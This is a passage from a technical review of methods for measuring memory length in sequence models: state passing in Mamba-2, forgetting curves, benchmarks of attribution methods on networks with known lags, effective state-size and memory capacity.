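Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trace the problem to the states the models meet in training. Training always starts from a state of zero and stops after a fixed length, so the model never practises on the states that arise later. In the smallest Mamba-2 model, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. They tried four ways of exposing models to more realistic starting states:

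- **Random noise** in the starting state helped the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 slightly and didn't help the larger ones.
- **Fitted noise**, with the mean and variance of real final states, worked for the models with 370 and 780 million parameters but not for the one with 1.3 billion.
- **State passing** starts each training text from the final state of a different text, except for a random tenth of cases that start from zero. It worked for all three.
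- **Truncated backpropagation through time** splits a long text into chunks and passes the state from one to the next. It worked about as well as state passing.

With state passing, 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, were enough for Mamba-2 to handle texts of 32,000 tokens. Since the text before each starting state is unrelated to the text after it, the model can learn to handle long texts from realistic starting states, without long training texts.

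After state passing, Effective Remembrance fell, especially for the earliest tokens, but the models became better at tasks that require distant information. For Mamba-2 models trained from scratch to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters, state passing raised the share of characters copied correctly on 300-character strings from 27% to 47%. So a model can have a more useful memory despite a lower Effective Remembrance. However, the gated linear attention model still responded very strongly to tokens about 512 steps back, a distance that matches its training length.

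Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, found a similar failure with a different method. They hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked Mamba-2 to recall it. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect within 8,000 tokens but did badly beyond 16,000, even when the number was recent. Old tokens stayed in the state and interfered with new ones. In one layer, three of the first eight state components that Chen and colleagues examined still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens, so the models could not have simply lost old information through fading.

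Cutting off the past improved predictions on long texts without any retraining. Chen and colleagues keep two states, the current one and the one from r steps earlier, and subtract the older one after scaling it by how much it has decayed since. In the 0.9 model, this is h(t) − 0.9^r·h(t − r), which leaves exactly the contribution of the last r inputs. In a model with several layers, each layer has its own window, and an upper layer receives outputs that already summarise older inputs. The total reach is therefore longer than r, so this way of limiting memory takes little compute but is not a strict window ablation.

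*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) finds that weaker gating, which slows forgetting, helps state space models retrieve facts from the context, while stronger gating helps them handle longer texts. A long span may therefore help at the lengths a model was trained on and hurt at longer ones.

An experimenter who wants to attribute a decline to old memories also needs a run without them. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares agents that keep their memory between attempts at a maze with the same agents after their memory is wiped. For two versions of one memory design, performance collapsed when the memory was kept but stayed near its early level when it was wiped, which suggests that old memories caused the decline. A Transformer with the full history declined even after a wipe, so its old history can't be the whole cause. These results are averages from a single maze, with no test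 of whether chance could explain the differences.

### The forgetting curve

The forgetting curve applies replacement to a copying task with a known lag. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting Curve*, give a language model a passage from a book twice in a row. They use the first half of the repetition to show the model that it should copy, then count how many tokens it predicts correctly in the second half. At each step they supply the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

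A language model can guess many of these tokens from grammar and meaning alone. Liu and colleagues therefore run a second test in which unrelated text of the same length replaces the first passage. The difference in accuracy between the two tests is the benefit of having seen the passage before. Each token's source is one passage length back, so a longer passage tests a longer lag.

The curve yields two lengths. The fine length is the longest passage the model copies with over 99% accuracy, and the coarse length is the longest passage for which copying beats ordinary prediction by at least one percentage point.

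| Model | Stated or training context | Fine length | Coarse length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-base (8B) | 8,000 | 4,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Llama-2-base-32k (7B) | 32,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Mistral-base-v0.2 (7B) | 32,000 | 22,000 | Over 30,000 |
| Mamba (2.8B) | 2,000 | 0 | 2,300 |
| RWKV (7B) | 4,000 | 265 | 3,600 |

Memory lengths of 4,000 and 20,000 are both correct for Llama-2-base-32k by these definitions. The curve was stable whether Liu and colleagues took the unrelated text from other English books or from Chinese answers written by a language model. Random tokens gave a different baseline, which is a good reason to replace missing text with real text.

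Beyond their training lengths, the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV predicted the passage less accurately when they had already seen it than when they had seen unrelated text. In the Transformers, the two accuracies converged. A measure that reports only how much memory helps can miss this kind of harm. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder--Decoder LLMs* (2026), for example, compares a system's answers about a conversation with its answers after its stored memory is set to zero. The paper's recall rate divides the gain by the largest possible gain but counts every loss as zero. Suppose the system scores 0.5 on every question without memory, and memory raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The average recall rate is then 0.1, although the memory has no overall benefit. The paper also fits a curve that cannot rise with lag, so it would smooth out a dip like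 the one in *IntentTwin*.

The forgetting curve can test lags only up to half the total length, because the passage appears twice. A longer passage also increases the amount to remember, as with Ziv's lengthened strings.

The result also depends heavily on what the model learned to do. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, ran a similar test on two language models of about 340 million parameters, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. One uses standard attention, and the other, DeltaNet, compresses the past into a fixed-size state. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, standard attention copied 95.4% of tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, the same as without seeing the passage first, so by this test it retained almost nothing of the passage.

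Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained the same DeltaNet model to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%, with no increase in the size of its state. After further training on longer passages, its accuracy at 16,384 tokens reached 98%. The original forgetting curve had therefore measured what the model had learned to do, and was weak evidence of how far back its architecture could reach.

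After such training, the gap between copying and prediction can widen partly because the baseline is lower. Accuracy without the source passage fell from 49.4% to 22.4% because the model had become worse at ordinary prediction. Lindqvist and Orvieto report accuracy both with and without the passage, so readers can see that most of DeltaNet's improvement at 4,096 tokens came from better copying.

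## How have attribution methods done where the important steps are known?

Window ablation finds how far back a model looks, but not which inputs within that distance matter. Attribution methods score every input step by its importance to a particular output, so they return a whole influence profile. Most of the tests below use some of these five:

- **Gradient**, also called saliency, is the derivative of the output with respect to the input.
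- **Gradient × input** multiplies that derivative by the input's value. In a linear model, this is the amount the input contributes to the output.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the derivative while the inputs move in a straight line from a baseline, usually all zeros, to their actual values. It then multiplies the average by the input's change along the way. This helps with saturated units, because part of the line crosses their steep region.
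- **Occlusion** replaces an input with a baseline value and records how much the output changes.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the output and passes its score back through the network, splitting each unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to what they contributed.

An experimenter who knows the important steps can compute *recall among the top n*, the share of important steps that are among the n highest-scoring steps. The *area under the precision-recall curve* does not require choosing n. It is roughly the average of the precision at each important step in the ranking, where precision is the share of steps up to and including that one that are important. If two steps out of 96 are important and they rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the area is about 0.75. A random ranking would score only a few hundredths.

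### Networks with weights set by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) tested attribution methods on four LSTMs with weights set by hand, as in the seven-slot network. All four networks solve their tasks perfectly.

| Network | Task | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Does the string have more a's than b's? | A running count |
| Subsequence, counters | Does it contain a then b, b then c, c then d, or d then c, with any gap between them? | Seven counts |
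| Subsequence, automaton | The same | One of a fixed set of states, plus the latest symbol |
| Brackets | Which closing bracket must come next? | A stack of unclosed brackets |

In the counting task, every symbol matters equally, whatever its lag. Gradient × input and integrated gradients matched this. The plain gradient was zero everywhere because Hao added the derivatives for the two slots in each symbol's vector, one for a and one for b, which are equal and opposite. The matrix norm in Temporal Range would not cancel them.

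The two subsequence networks give the same answer to every string, but their attribution scores are very different. Hao deleted symbols in order of score, highest first, until the string no longer contained any of the subsequences. The table shows how much of the string this removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counters | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
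| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

On the automaton network, the gradient, gradient × input and LRP give a nonzero score only to the last symbol. An average lag based on these scores would be 0, even if the answer depended on an *a* from 200 steps back.

Occlusion does better because the automaton network treats a blanked symbol as a return to its starting state. Blanking one symbol therefore also erases everything before it, much as window ablation does. In the string aacb, occlusion marks the second a, the c and the b. The c is a false mark, since the answer depends only on the a's and the b. But occlusion still gets the memory length right, because the farthest marked symbol is at lag 2 and the shortest window that gives the right answer is the last three symbols,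 acb.

The same string causes the opposite problem on the counter network, where occlusion gives both a's a score of 0 because removing either one leaves the other to complete the subsequence. Any method that removes one input at a time can miss a distant dependence if the information appears twice.

The two networks agree on every legal string, so swapping symbols for other legal symbols and checking only the answer would give identical results for both. They differ on blank symbols and infinitesimal changes, which never occur in the task. The same objection applies to window ablation with a history that never occurred in training.

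Saturation explains several other failures. On the bracket network, all three gradient-based methods give zero everywhere, so an average lag would be undefined or would depend on rounding errors. Small changes in saturation can also change the scores without changing the model's behaviour. Integrated gradients gave visibly different scores for three versions of the counter network that classify strings identically and whose scaling factors differ by less than 0.001. When Hao brought the counting network's gates closer to fully open, LRP left prefixes with equal numbers of a's and b's blank in 99.8% of test strings, up from 22%, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

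These networks are extreme cases, and trained networks may saturate less. Hao points out that we usually don't know which kind of computation a trained network has learned, so we can't tell in advance which attribution methods will work well on it.

### Small networks trained on arithmetic

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers from a sequence. They trained 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001. If an attribution method works, its scores for the two numbers should rise and fall with the numbers.

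Four methods passed on addition: gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition (which splits the network's state into the part due to chosen inputs and the rest) and a version of LRP that gives gates no share of the score. Only gradient × input and that version of LRP passed on subtraction. Occlusion may have failed because subtraction, unlike addition, requires the network to remember which number came first. If blanking the first number makes the network treat the second as the first, the output changes from a − b to b, so occlusion records a change of a − 2b instead of the a that the first number contributed.

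*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) adds that methods which fail this test also give a noticeable share of the score to steps that clearly don't matter, which distorts an average lag. The successful version of LRP also got worse in LSTMs with more memory cells, so passing the test on a one-cell network is weak evidence that a method works on larger ones.

### Do scores fade for early steps?

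A recurrent network's output can have a tiny derivative with respect to an early input either because the network has forgotten that input or because the derivative doesn't capture how the network uses it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that an LSTM's saliency scores fade so much that they can't reliably show which early steps matter. The derivative is a product with one factor for each later step. If the terms involving the recurrent weights vanish, each factor is proportional to the forget gate.

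The printed formula exaggerates the fading. It multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh function at every step, but for a value held in the LSTM's cell these factors apply only once, when the network reads the value out. Suppose the forget gate is 1, the output gate is 0.8 and the slope is 0.75. The printed formula multiplies the derivative by 0.6 at every step, leaving about 0.0000002 after 30 steps, whereas the correct factor is 0.6 at any distance. In this approximation, the derivative fades with distance only when the forget gate erases the stored value, so the fading reflects real forgetting.

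The experiments are better evidence. Each example is random noise with 100 features over 100 steps. A block of features has 1 added in one class and 1 subtracted in the other. The LSTM has to identify the class at the end.

| Steps with the block | Accuracy | Overlap with the data | Distance from the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 1.006 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 1.003 |
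| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.985 |

The distance is 0 for a perfect map of the important inputs and 1 for a blank one. On the early block, the LSTM performs close to chance, so a map that marks those steps as unimportant may be correct. The middle block is more informative because the network must be using inputs at least 30 steps from the end. Yet the map for that block is no better than a blank one.

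But both scores depend on the absolute size of the derivatives. A confident classifier can have small derivatives everywhere, and a map with the right shape but tiny values would get the same scores as a blank map. An average lag ignores overall scale, so it might still have been right for this network.

As a remedy, Ismail and colleagues propose an LSTM that attends directly to earlier inputs. It reaches 100% accuracy on all three blocks, with an overlap of 0.10 to 0.12. But it is a different model, so we can't use its scores to determine how far back the ordinary LSTM's memory reached.

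*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, compared ten attribution methods on 70 synthetic datasets, with two types of LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer. It reported only models with accuracy above 95%, which rules out most cases where the model hadn't learned the task. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring inputs reduced accuracy at about the same rate as masking inputs at random. Fading derivatives can't fully explain this, because the methods that replace inputs instead of differentiating did no better. One possible reason is that a model with many informative inputs can lose a lot of them and still answer correctly.

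Across the architectures, the methods identified the right time steps more reliably than the right features within them, and often marked nearly every feature at an informative step. These feature errors hardly matter for measuring memory length, because all features at a step have the same lag. The architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did.

### Planted signals

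Time-series researchers often put a dependence at a known lag into their data and check whether an attribution method finds it in a trained model. In *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning*, Kurochkin (2020) generated ten sets of series that depended on each other at lags of up to 250 steps. He trained networks to predict one series in each set, then searched for a small set of inputs that preserved the prediction.

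Attribution recovered none of the planted dependencies from the LSTM in any set. From the GRU, it recovered about a tenth in two sets and none in the rest. From a stack of convolutional networks with different window lengths, it recovered between 50% and 100%, averaging 73%, with few false positives. Kurochkin found that success depended closely on how well the network predicted new data, so the recurrent networks probably never learned the dependencies. The dependencies missed in the convolutional networks were often weak. If a missed dependency is the one with the longest lag, the measured span can be far too short even when precision is perfect.

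In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Mysore (2026) builds a series with two known lags. Each value is 0.6 times the value 3 steps earlier plus 0.25 times the value 12 steps earlier, plus noise. The model sees 96 steps and forecasts the next 16. It adds a linear branch to a branch built from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, whose connections are learned curves instead of single weights. Mysore proposes an attribution method for those curves and compares it with two standard ones.

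| Score | Mysore's method | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, top 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Recall, top 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Recall, top 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Area | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The standard methods do better, partly because they explain the whole model, while Mysore's method explains only the nonlinear branch. The planted signal is linear, so the linear branch could carry both lags by itself. The recall values are also coarse, all multiples of one sixth, as three training runs with two lags each would give. The random ranking was lucky to find 17% of the lags, since five guesses out of 96 should find about 5% on average.

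The labels are also incomplete. Lags 3 and 12, counted back from the first forecast step, are the only ones that matter for that step, but other lags matter for later steps. The second step depends on the inputs one step after those two, and so on, so a perfect 16-step forecast uses all of the last 12 inputs. Substituting the planted equation into itself gives the effect of each input on the sum of the 16 forecasts.

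| Lag | Effect on the sum | Labelled important? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 1.93 each | No |
| 12 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 9 to 11 | 0.64 each | No |
| 4 to 8 | 0.49 to 0.54 each | No |

If a method adds up the effects on all 16 forecast steps, perfect attribution scores for a perfect model would rank the two labelled lags first and fourth. That ranking gives an area of 0.75 instead of 1. The best run of Mysore's method had an area of exactly 0.75, so its ranking may have been correct. The average results do contain real errors, because perfect attribution scores would put both lags in the top five every time.

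Other benchmarks use a planted shape instead of a planted lag. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) added a pulse, a raised level, a sine wave or a slope at a random position in 150 steps of noise. The two classes differ in the shape's height or in its length (30 or 60 steps). The researchers rescaled the area under the precision-recall curve so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

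The average scores ran from −0.18 to 0.75. The highest came from the least accurate network, which classified 72% of its examples correctly. A network that could always tell a 30-step raised level from a 60-step one got scores between −0.18 and 0.15. Baer and colleagues suggest that attribution for raised levels concentrates on the points where the level changes. A network can measure the length of a raised stretch from its two ends, so the low scores may mean that the labels did not mark the steps the network used.

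They also used a test that needs no labels. It replaces the highest-scoring steps first in one run and the lowest-scoring steps first in another, then compares how much the model's confidence drops. Judged against the labels, attributions scored better for the class with the higher or longer shape in seven of eight datasets, but on the replacement test they scored better for the other class in six. Correlations between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Both could be right, because the labels mark where the task's information is and the replacement test measures what the model responds to.

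*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package for building such datasets and scoring attributions. Baer warns that a model may learn an accidental difference between the classes instead of the planted shape. The 2025 experiments by Baer and colleagues may contain such a difference. If they standardised each series separately, a higher shape would shrink the noise around it. For a raised level lasting 60 of the 150 steps, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.90 at height 1 and 0.71 at height 2. A network could then identify the class from steps outside the labelled region.

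### From the right steps to the right length

Even a perfect ranking of the important steps doesn't guarantee the right average lag. The scores that rank steps don't take into account how far a false mark lies from the truth, but an average lag does. In Hao's bracket network, LRP gives its highest score to the bracket that determines the answer, but it also gives smaller scores to older unclosed brackets, which have no effect on the answer. Suppose three square brackets are still open, at lags 2, 100 and 200, and their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The average lag is

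(1 × 2 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 200) / 1.75 = 58.3

The answer does not depend on anything beyond lag 2, but the correct bracket still ranks first. Recall for the top step and the area under the precision-recall curve are therefore both perfect.

A method can also miss most of the important steps and still get the average and farthest lags right. If a raised level runs from lag 40 to lag 99 and a method marks only the two ends, it misses 58 of the 60 labelled steps. But its marks have the same average lag as the whole stretch, 69.5, and the same farthest lag, 99.

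The error in an average lag is the share of the total score on false marks, multiplied by how much farther away those marks are, on average, than the true ones. If the false marks average 100 steps farther away, they must hold less than 1% of the total score to keep the error below one step. Relevance mass accuracy, a metric in Baer's package, is the share of the score on the labelled steps. It is more useful than a ranking score for judging an average lag, but the experimenter still needs to know where the rest of the score falls.

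The median lag in the bracket example is 2, which is correct. But the median for the one-step forecast in Mysore's signal is 3, and an engineer who used it to set the context length would lose the input at lag 12.

Ignoring faint marks can remove real dependences along with false ones. The false mark at lag 100 has 50% of the highest score in its example, while the real dependence at lag 12 has only 42% of the strength of the one at lag 3, so any cutoff that removes the false mark would also remove the real one. An experimenter can tell them apart by replacing the inputs with realistic alternatives. Changing the old square brackets to round ones doesn't change the network's answer, but changing the value at lag 12 changes the forecast.

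## Do measures of how much is stored pass tests of recall?

How much a model stores is different from how far back its memory goes. Holding one bit for 1,000 steps takes hardly any storage, while holding 1,000 bits for one step takes a lot. Average lags and window ablation measure how far back the memory goes. Effective state-size and memory capacity measure how much is stored, which reveals the distance in some models but not in others.

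### Counting the values a layer has to carry

In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that attention, convolutions and linear recurrences all compute each output as a weighted sum of inputs. The weights form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. A convolution uses the same matrix for every sequence, while attention computes a new one from each sequence.

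The effective state-size (ESS) at step i is meant to measure how much a layer must remember at that step. It is the rank of the block of this matrix with the rows from step i onwards and the columns before step i. This block contains every effect of past inputs on present and future outputs. For a layer with a fixed matrix, the ESS is the smallest number of values that could carry those effects forward.

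For example, suppose one channel simply delays its input by three steps, in a sequence with steps numbered 0 to 7. This is the block at step 4:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three inputs have arrived but have not yet been output, so the rank is 3, the same as the lag. Near the ends of the sequence the rank is lower, because fewer inputs have arrived or fewer outputs remain. Parnichkun and colleagues usually average ESS over all positions. For a delay of k steps in a sequence of ℓ steps, that average is k(ℓ − k)/(ℓ − 1), which is 2.1 here and 7.1 for a ten-step delay in a 32-step sequence. An experimenter can recover k by looking only at the middle of a long sequence.

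On a single channel with a constant influence profile, the rank equals the longest lag if the model has one. A model that uses only lags 1 and 19 has rank 19. The 0.9 model has no longest lag, and its rank is 1. Its rank would still be 1 with a decay factor of 0.99, which would raise its average lag to 99 steps.

The exact rank is also fragile. If we cut off the 0.9 model's influence after lag 100, no weight changes by more than 0.00003, but the rank jumps from 1 to 100. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore use two approximate versions, both based on the block's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction:

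- **Tolerance-ESS** counts the singular values above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, it stays at 1 for the cut-off 0.9 model.
- **Entropy-ESS** needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p, then computes exp(−Σ p·ln p). If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is r.

The ESS of the hand-built network with seven slots depends on the threshold. If each digit is a separate channel, with an input of 1 when that digit appears and 0 otherwise, the singular values away from the ends of the sequence are 1.06, 1.01, 0.96, 0.0099 and 0.00099. The thresholds that Parnichkun and colleagues tried, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, give an ESS of 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The ESS equals the required span at 0.1 and the used span at 0.00001. Entropy-ESS is 3.06.

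None of these numbers has to grow with distance when there are several channels. A channel that holds one value for 1,000 steps has an ESS of 1, and so does each of 1,000 channels that delay their input by one step. The average per channel, which Parnichkun and colleagues use for most of their experiments, is therefore 1 in both cases, while the totals are 1 and 1,000.

When the matrix depends on the inputs, ESS is only a lower bound on the state a recurrence would need. Suppose an attention layer reads K 4 B 7 T 2, then the query B, and puts all its weight on the 7. Just before the query, only one output remains, so the block has one row and the rank is 1. But a recurrent layer would have to hold all three pairs at that point, because any of the three keys could come next.

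### A capacity with a proven value

Memory capacity is the summed accuracy of recalling each past input, and its correct value is sometimes known from theory. Ballarin and colleagues trace the measure to a 2002 report by Herbert Jaeger on echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights where only the output weights are trained. If the inputs are independent, the capacity lies between 1 and the number of units, N. Linear networks reach N except in degenerate cases, which have probability 0 when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

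Two networks can both have a capacity of 7 but differ greatly in how far back they recall inputs. A row of seven slots recalls the inputs at lags 0 to 6 perfectly and nothing older. Another network has seven units connected in a ring, with the input fed into one of them, and each unit multiplies its value by 0.9 and passes it to the next. The ring recalls 77% of the variance at each lag from 0 to 6, 18% at each lag from 7 to 13, 4% at each lag from 14 to 20, and so on.

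Many published measurements for linear networks nevertheless differed from N, and researchers recommended some designs over others because of those differences. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the differences to numerical errors, which can make a measurement too high or too low.

Simulations overestimate capacity. In a finite sample, the state has small chance correlations even with inputs it has completely forgotten. The recall formula squares these correlations, so they always add to the total. For a network of N units simulated for T steps, the main part of the error at lag τ is N/(T − τ). With 100 units and lags up to 500, this adds about 69 to the true capacity of 100 in a simulation of 1,000 steps, and about 5 in one of 10,000 steps.

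Calculating the measure directly gives values that are too low. The calculation inverts the state's covariance matrix, which can be nearly singular. Each older input affects the state mostly in directions that newer inputs also affect, and the part of its effect in new directions shrinks very fast. Ballarin and colleagues found that the size of this part is close to the product of the network's largest eigenvalues, with one more eigenvalue included for each step back. If 100 eigenvalues are spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.9, this part shrinks to around 10⁻²⁵ of its original size by lag 99. Standard double-precision arithmetic has a relative precision of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so software can't reliably distinguish a part this small from zero.

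However, a state computed at the same precision would also lose those faint traces to rounding, so a decoder couldn't recover them. The theoretical value of N assumes unlimited precision, so the lower number may be closer to the memory that a real network can use.

Ballarin and colleagues propose a remedy that avoids the inversion. They put the traces of inputs at successive lags in the columns of a matrix and compute N perpendicular unit vectors from it, which give the recall at each lag. They prove that a linear network's recall curve doesn't depend on its input weights, so they average the curve over 1,000 random sets of input weights to reduce the remaining error. The averaged curves fall steadily with lag, as theory requires.

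The match between the total and N is less informative, because the squared lengths of N unit vectors always add up to N. The method would return this total even for a network whose true capacity was lower. The method could get the recall values at individual lags wrong, so they are the better test.

In nonlinear networks, the capacity also depends on the size of the inputs. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) considers units that are linear for small values and saturate for large ones, with inputs that are randomly +σ or −σ. If σ is small enough, the network behaves like a linear one and its capacity is N. Once σ is large enough to saturate every unit, the state depends only on the sign of the latest input, and the capacity is 1. In simulations of three kinds of network with 30 units, the capacity always dropped to 1 as the inputs grew.

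Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has "no practical value", though they allow that it may offer some insight into a given model on a given input sequence. It does look like a poor way to compare architectures. But the measure describes a network together with its inputs, and the saturated network has lost its older inputs, so a capacity of 1 describes it correctly.

### Does effective state-size track recall?

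No theorem gives the right ESS for a trained network on associative recall. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore tested whether models with a higher ESS recall more accurately. They compared four kinds of layer:

- **Softmax attention**, the standard kind, whose state grows with the sequence.
- **Linear attention**, a recurrence with a fixed-size state that adds each new input and never fades.
- **Weighted linear attention**, which multiplies the state by learned decay factors that don't depend on the inputs.
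- **Gated linear attention**, which computes the decay factors from the inputs.

Each model had two of these layers and two ordinary feedforward layers. The main task was associative recall with several queries, using 8 to 128 key-value pairs in sequences of 64 to 2,048 tokens. Parnichkun and colleagues report similar trends on selective copying and on compression, in which a model has to encode a sequence as a single vector and then rebuild it from that vector.

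Across the trained models, accuracy correlated much more strongly with ESS per key-value pair than with nominal state size per pair. Nominal state size is the number of values per channel that the architecture provides. Dividing by the number of pairs can't explain the difference, because the division applies to both measures. Without that division, though, the correlation between accuracy and ESS largely disappears.

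ESS unsurprisingly has some advantage over nominal size, because it depends on the trained weights and so can differ between a model that learned the task and an otherwise identical one that didn't. Nominal size is fixed before training, so it is the same for both.

They also tracked ESS and accuracy within each model during training, which keeps the nominal size constant. The table shows the average correlations for gated linear attention, with average accuracy in brackets.

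| Nominal state size | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs | 128 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0 (1.0) | 0.1 (1.0) | 0.6 (0.8) | 0.3 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.0) |
| 64 | −0.1 (1.0) | 0.5 (1.0) | 0.9 (0.9) | 0.9 (0.6) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| 32 | 0.3 (1.0) | 0.5 (1.0) | 0.9 (0.9) | 1.0 (0.8) | 0.9 (0.6) |
| 16 | 0.6 (1.0) | 0.9 (0.7) | 0.9 (0.6) | 0.8 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.0) |
| 8 | 0.4 (0.8) | 0.8 (0.6) | 1.0 (0.2) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.9 (0.0) |

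Across the three kinds of recurrent layer, 45 of the 74 reported correlations are at least 0.5, and 13 are zero or negative. Parnichkun and colleagues attribute the low correlations on easy tasks to spare capacity. A model with a large state and only eight pairs to remember can learn the task without using more of its state than it did at the start of training. Spare capacity may also explain why the correlation for softmax attention was negative at every size with eight pairs.

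It doesn't cover the top right corner of the table, where the task is hardest and the correlation is −0.5. The models there failed to learn, so the correlation may mostly reflect noise in accuracies close to zero. But in the bottom right corner, accuracy also rounds to zero and the correlations are 0.9. A strong correlation can therefore occur in models that answer almost no queries correctly.

Each of these correlations also rests on only about seven points per model. Parnichkun and colleagues measured ESS and accuracy every 10 epochs over 70 epochs of training, and left out the untrained model because ESS tends to fall at first while accuracy stays the same. Anything else that rises steadily during training, such as the size of the weights, could correlate with accuracy just as well.

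### Full states and empty ones

ESS is more useful for diagnosing why a model fails. Parnichkun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure by dividing ESS by nominal state size. In *state saturation*, the ratio is close to 1, so the model uses nearly all its memory and needs a larger state. They observed this in models with a nominal size of 8. In *state collapse*, the model has enough room but its ESS stays low during training. This happened to gated and weighted linear attention with 128 pairs, but not to plain linear attention.

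The decay factors are the likely cause. Both gated and weighted linear attention multiply the state by factors below 1 at every step, so the effects of distant inputs shrink towards zero and stop counting towards the rank. Plain linear attention has no such factors. However, the experiments used one learning rate for every model, and Okpekpe and Orvieto's findings about tuning suggest that a different rate might have prevented some of the collapses.

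Entropy-ESS can miss a collapse. For gated linear attention on 128 pairs, as the nominal size rises from 32 to 64 to 128, entropy-ESS per pair rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, but accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.2 to 0.0. The measure therefore ranks these three groups of models in reverse order of accuracy. Parnichkun and colleagues explain that when all the singular values are tiny, dividing by their sum can make the state appear heavily used. They therefore use tolerance-ESS to study collapse.

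### Why a correlation is a weaker test

A measure can correlate with accuracy without having the right value for any model. On 128 pairs, linear attention with a nominal size of 128 and weighted linear attention with a nominal size of 64 both have an entropy-ESS of about 0.2 per pair, but the linear attention models answer nearly every query correctly and the weighted ones almost none. Among groups of models whose average accuracy rounds to 1.0, entropy-ESS per pair ranges from 0.2 to 3.1. So an engineer couldn't tell from ESS per pair alone whether a model had enough memory for the task.

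This spread doesn't prove the measure wrong, because there is no single right value to compare it with. An ideal attention layer's ESS rises as the pairs arrive and falls as the last queries are answered, so its average depends on where the queries are placed. On a pure delay, by contrast, the rank should be k, so a result of 2k would be an error even if results across delays correlated perfectly with k.

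Changing ESS deliberately gives better evidence than watching it change. Parnichkun and colleagues did this by adding a training penalty that pulls the decay factors towards 1. On a task with 128 pairs and 4,096 tokens, gated and weighted linear attention did better than plain linear attention with the penalty and worse without it.

Without its short convolution, Mamba's recurrence failed to learn associative recall at nominal sizes from 16 to 256. Even before training, its ESS on random noise grew little as nominal size increased. Parnichkun and colleagues traced this to a rule that makes each additional component of the state fade faster than the one before, so that extra components add almost nothing. In a second intervention, they put the same rule into a gated linear attention model and then slowed all the fading by a constant factor. The slower fading raised ESS before training and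 accuracy after it, with the nominal size unchanged at 256.

Both interventions slow the model's forgetting, which also lets distant inputs have more influence. Slower forgetting helped these models, but the interventions can't separate the benefit of storing more information from the benefit of storing it for longer.

An attempt to compress trained layers came closest to testing the definition of ESS. If ESS counts the values a layer needs, a layer with a low ESS should fit into a smaller state. Parnichkun and colleagues trained layers with nominal sizes of 16 to 128 to imitate gated linear attention layers with a nominal size of 256. At every smaller size, the error was larger when the original layer had a higher ESS. This supports using ESS to predict which layers will compress well. However, the result is a correlation, and it used the minimum ESS over samples and channels, which they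 chose because it showed the trend most clearly. They could have tested the value of ESS, and not just how it ranks layers, by checking whether the error drops sharply once the smaller layer's size reaches the original's ESS.

### From synthetic recall to language

In language models, a large ESS was not enough for good recall. Parnichkun and colleagues tracked ESS token by token while several pre-trained models read unrelated sentences. In Falcon Mamba 7B, ESS dropped at the tokens separating the sentences, as if the model were clearing its memory for a new subject.

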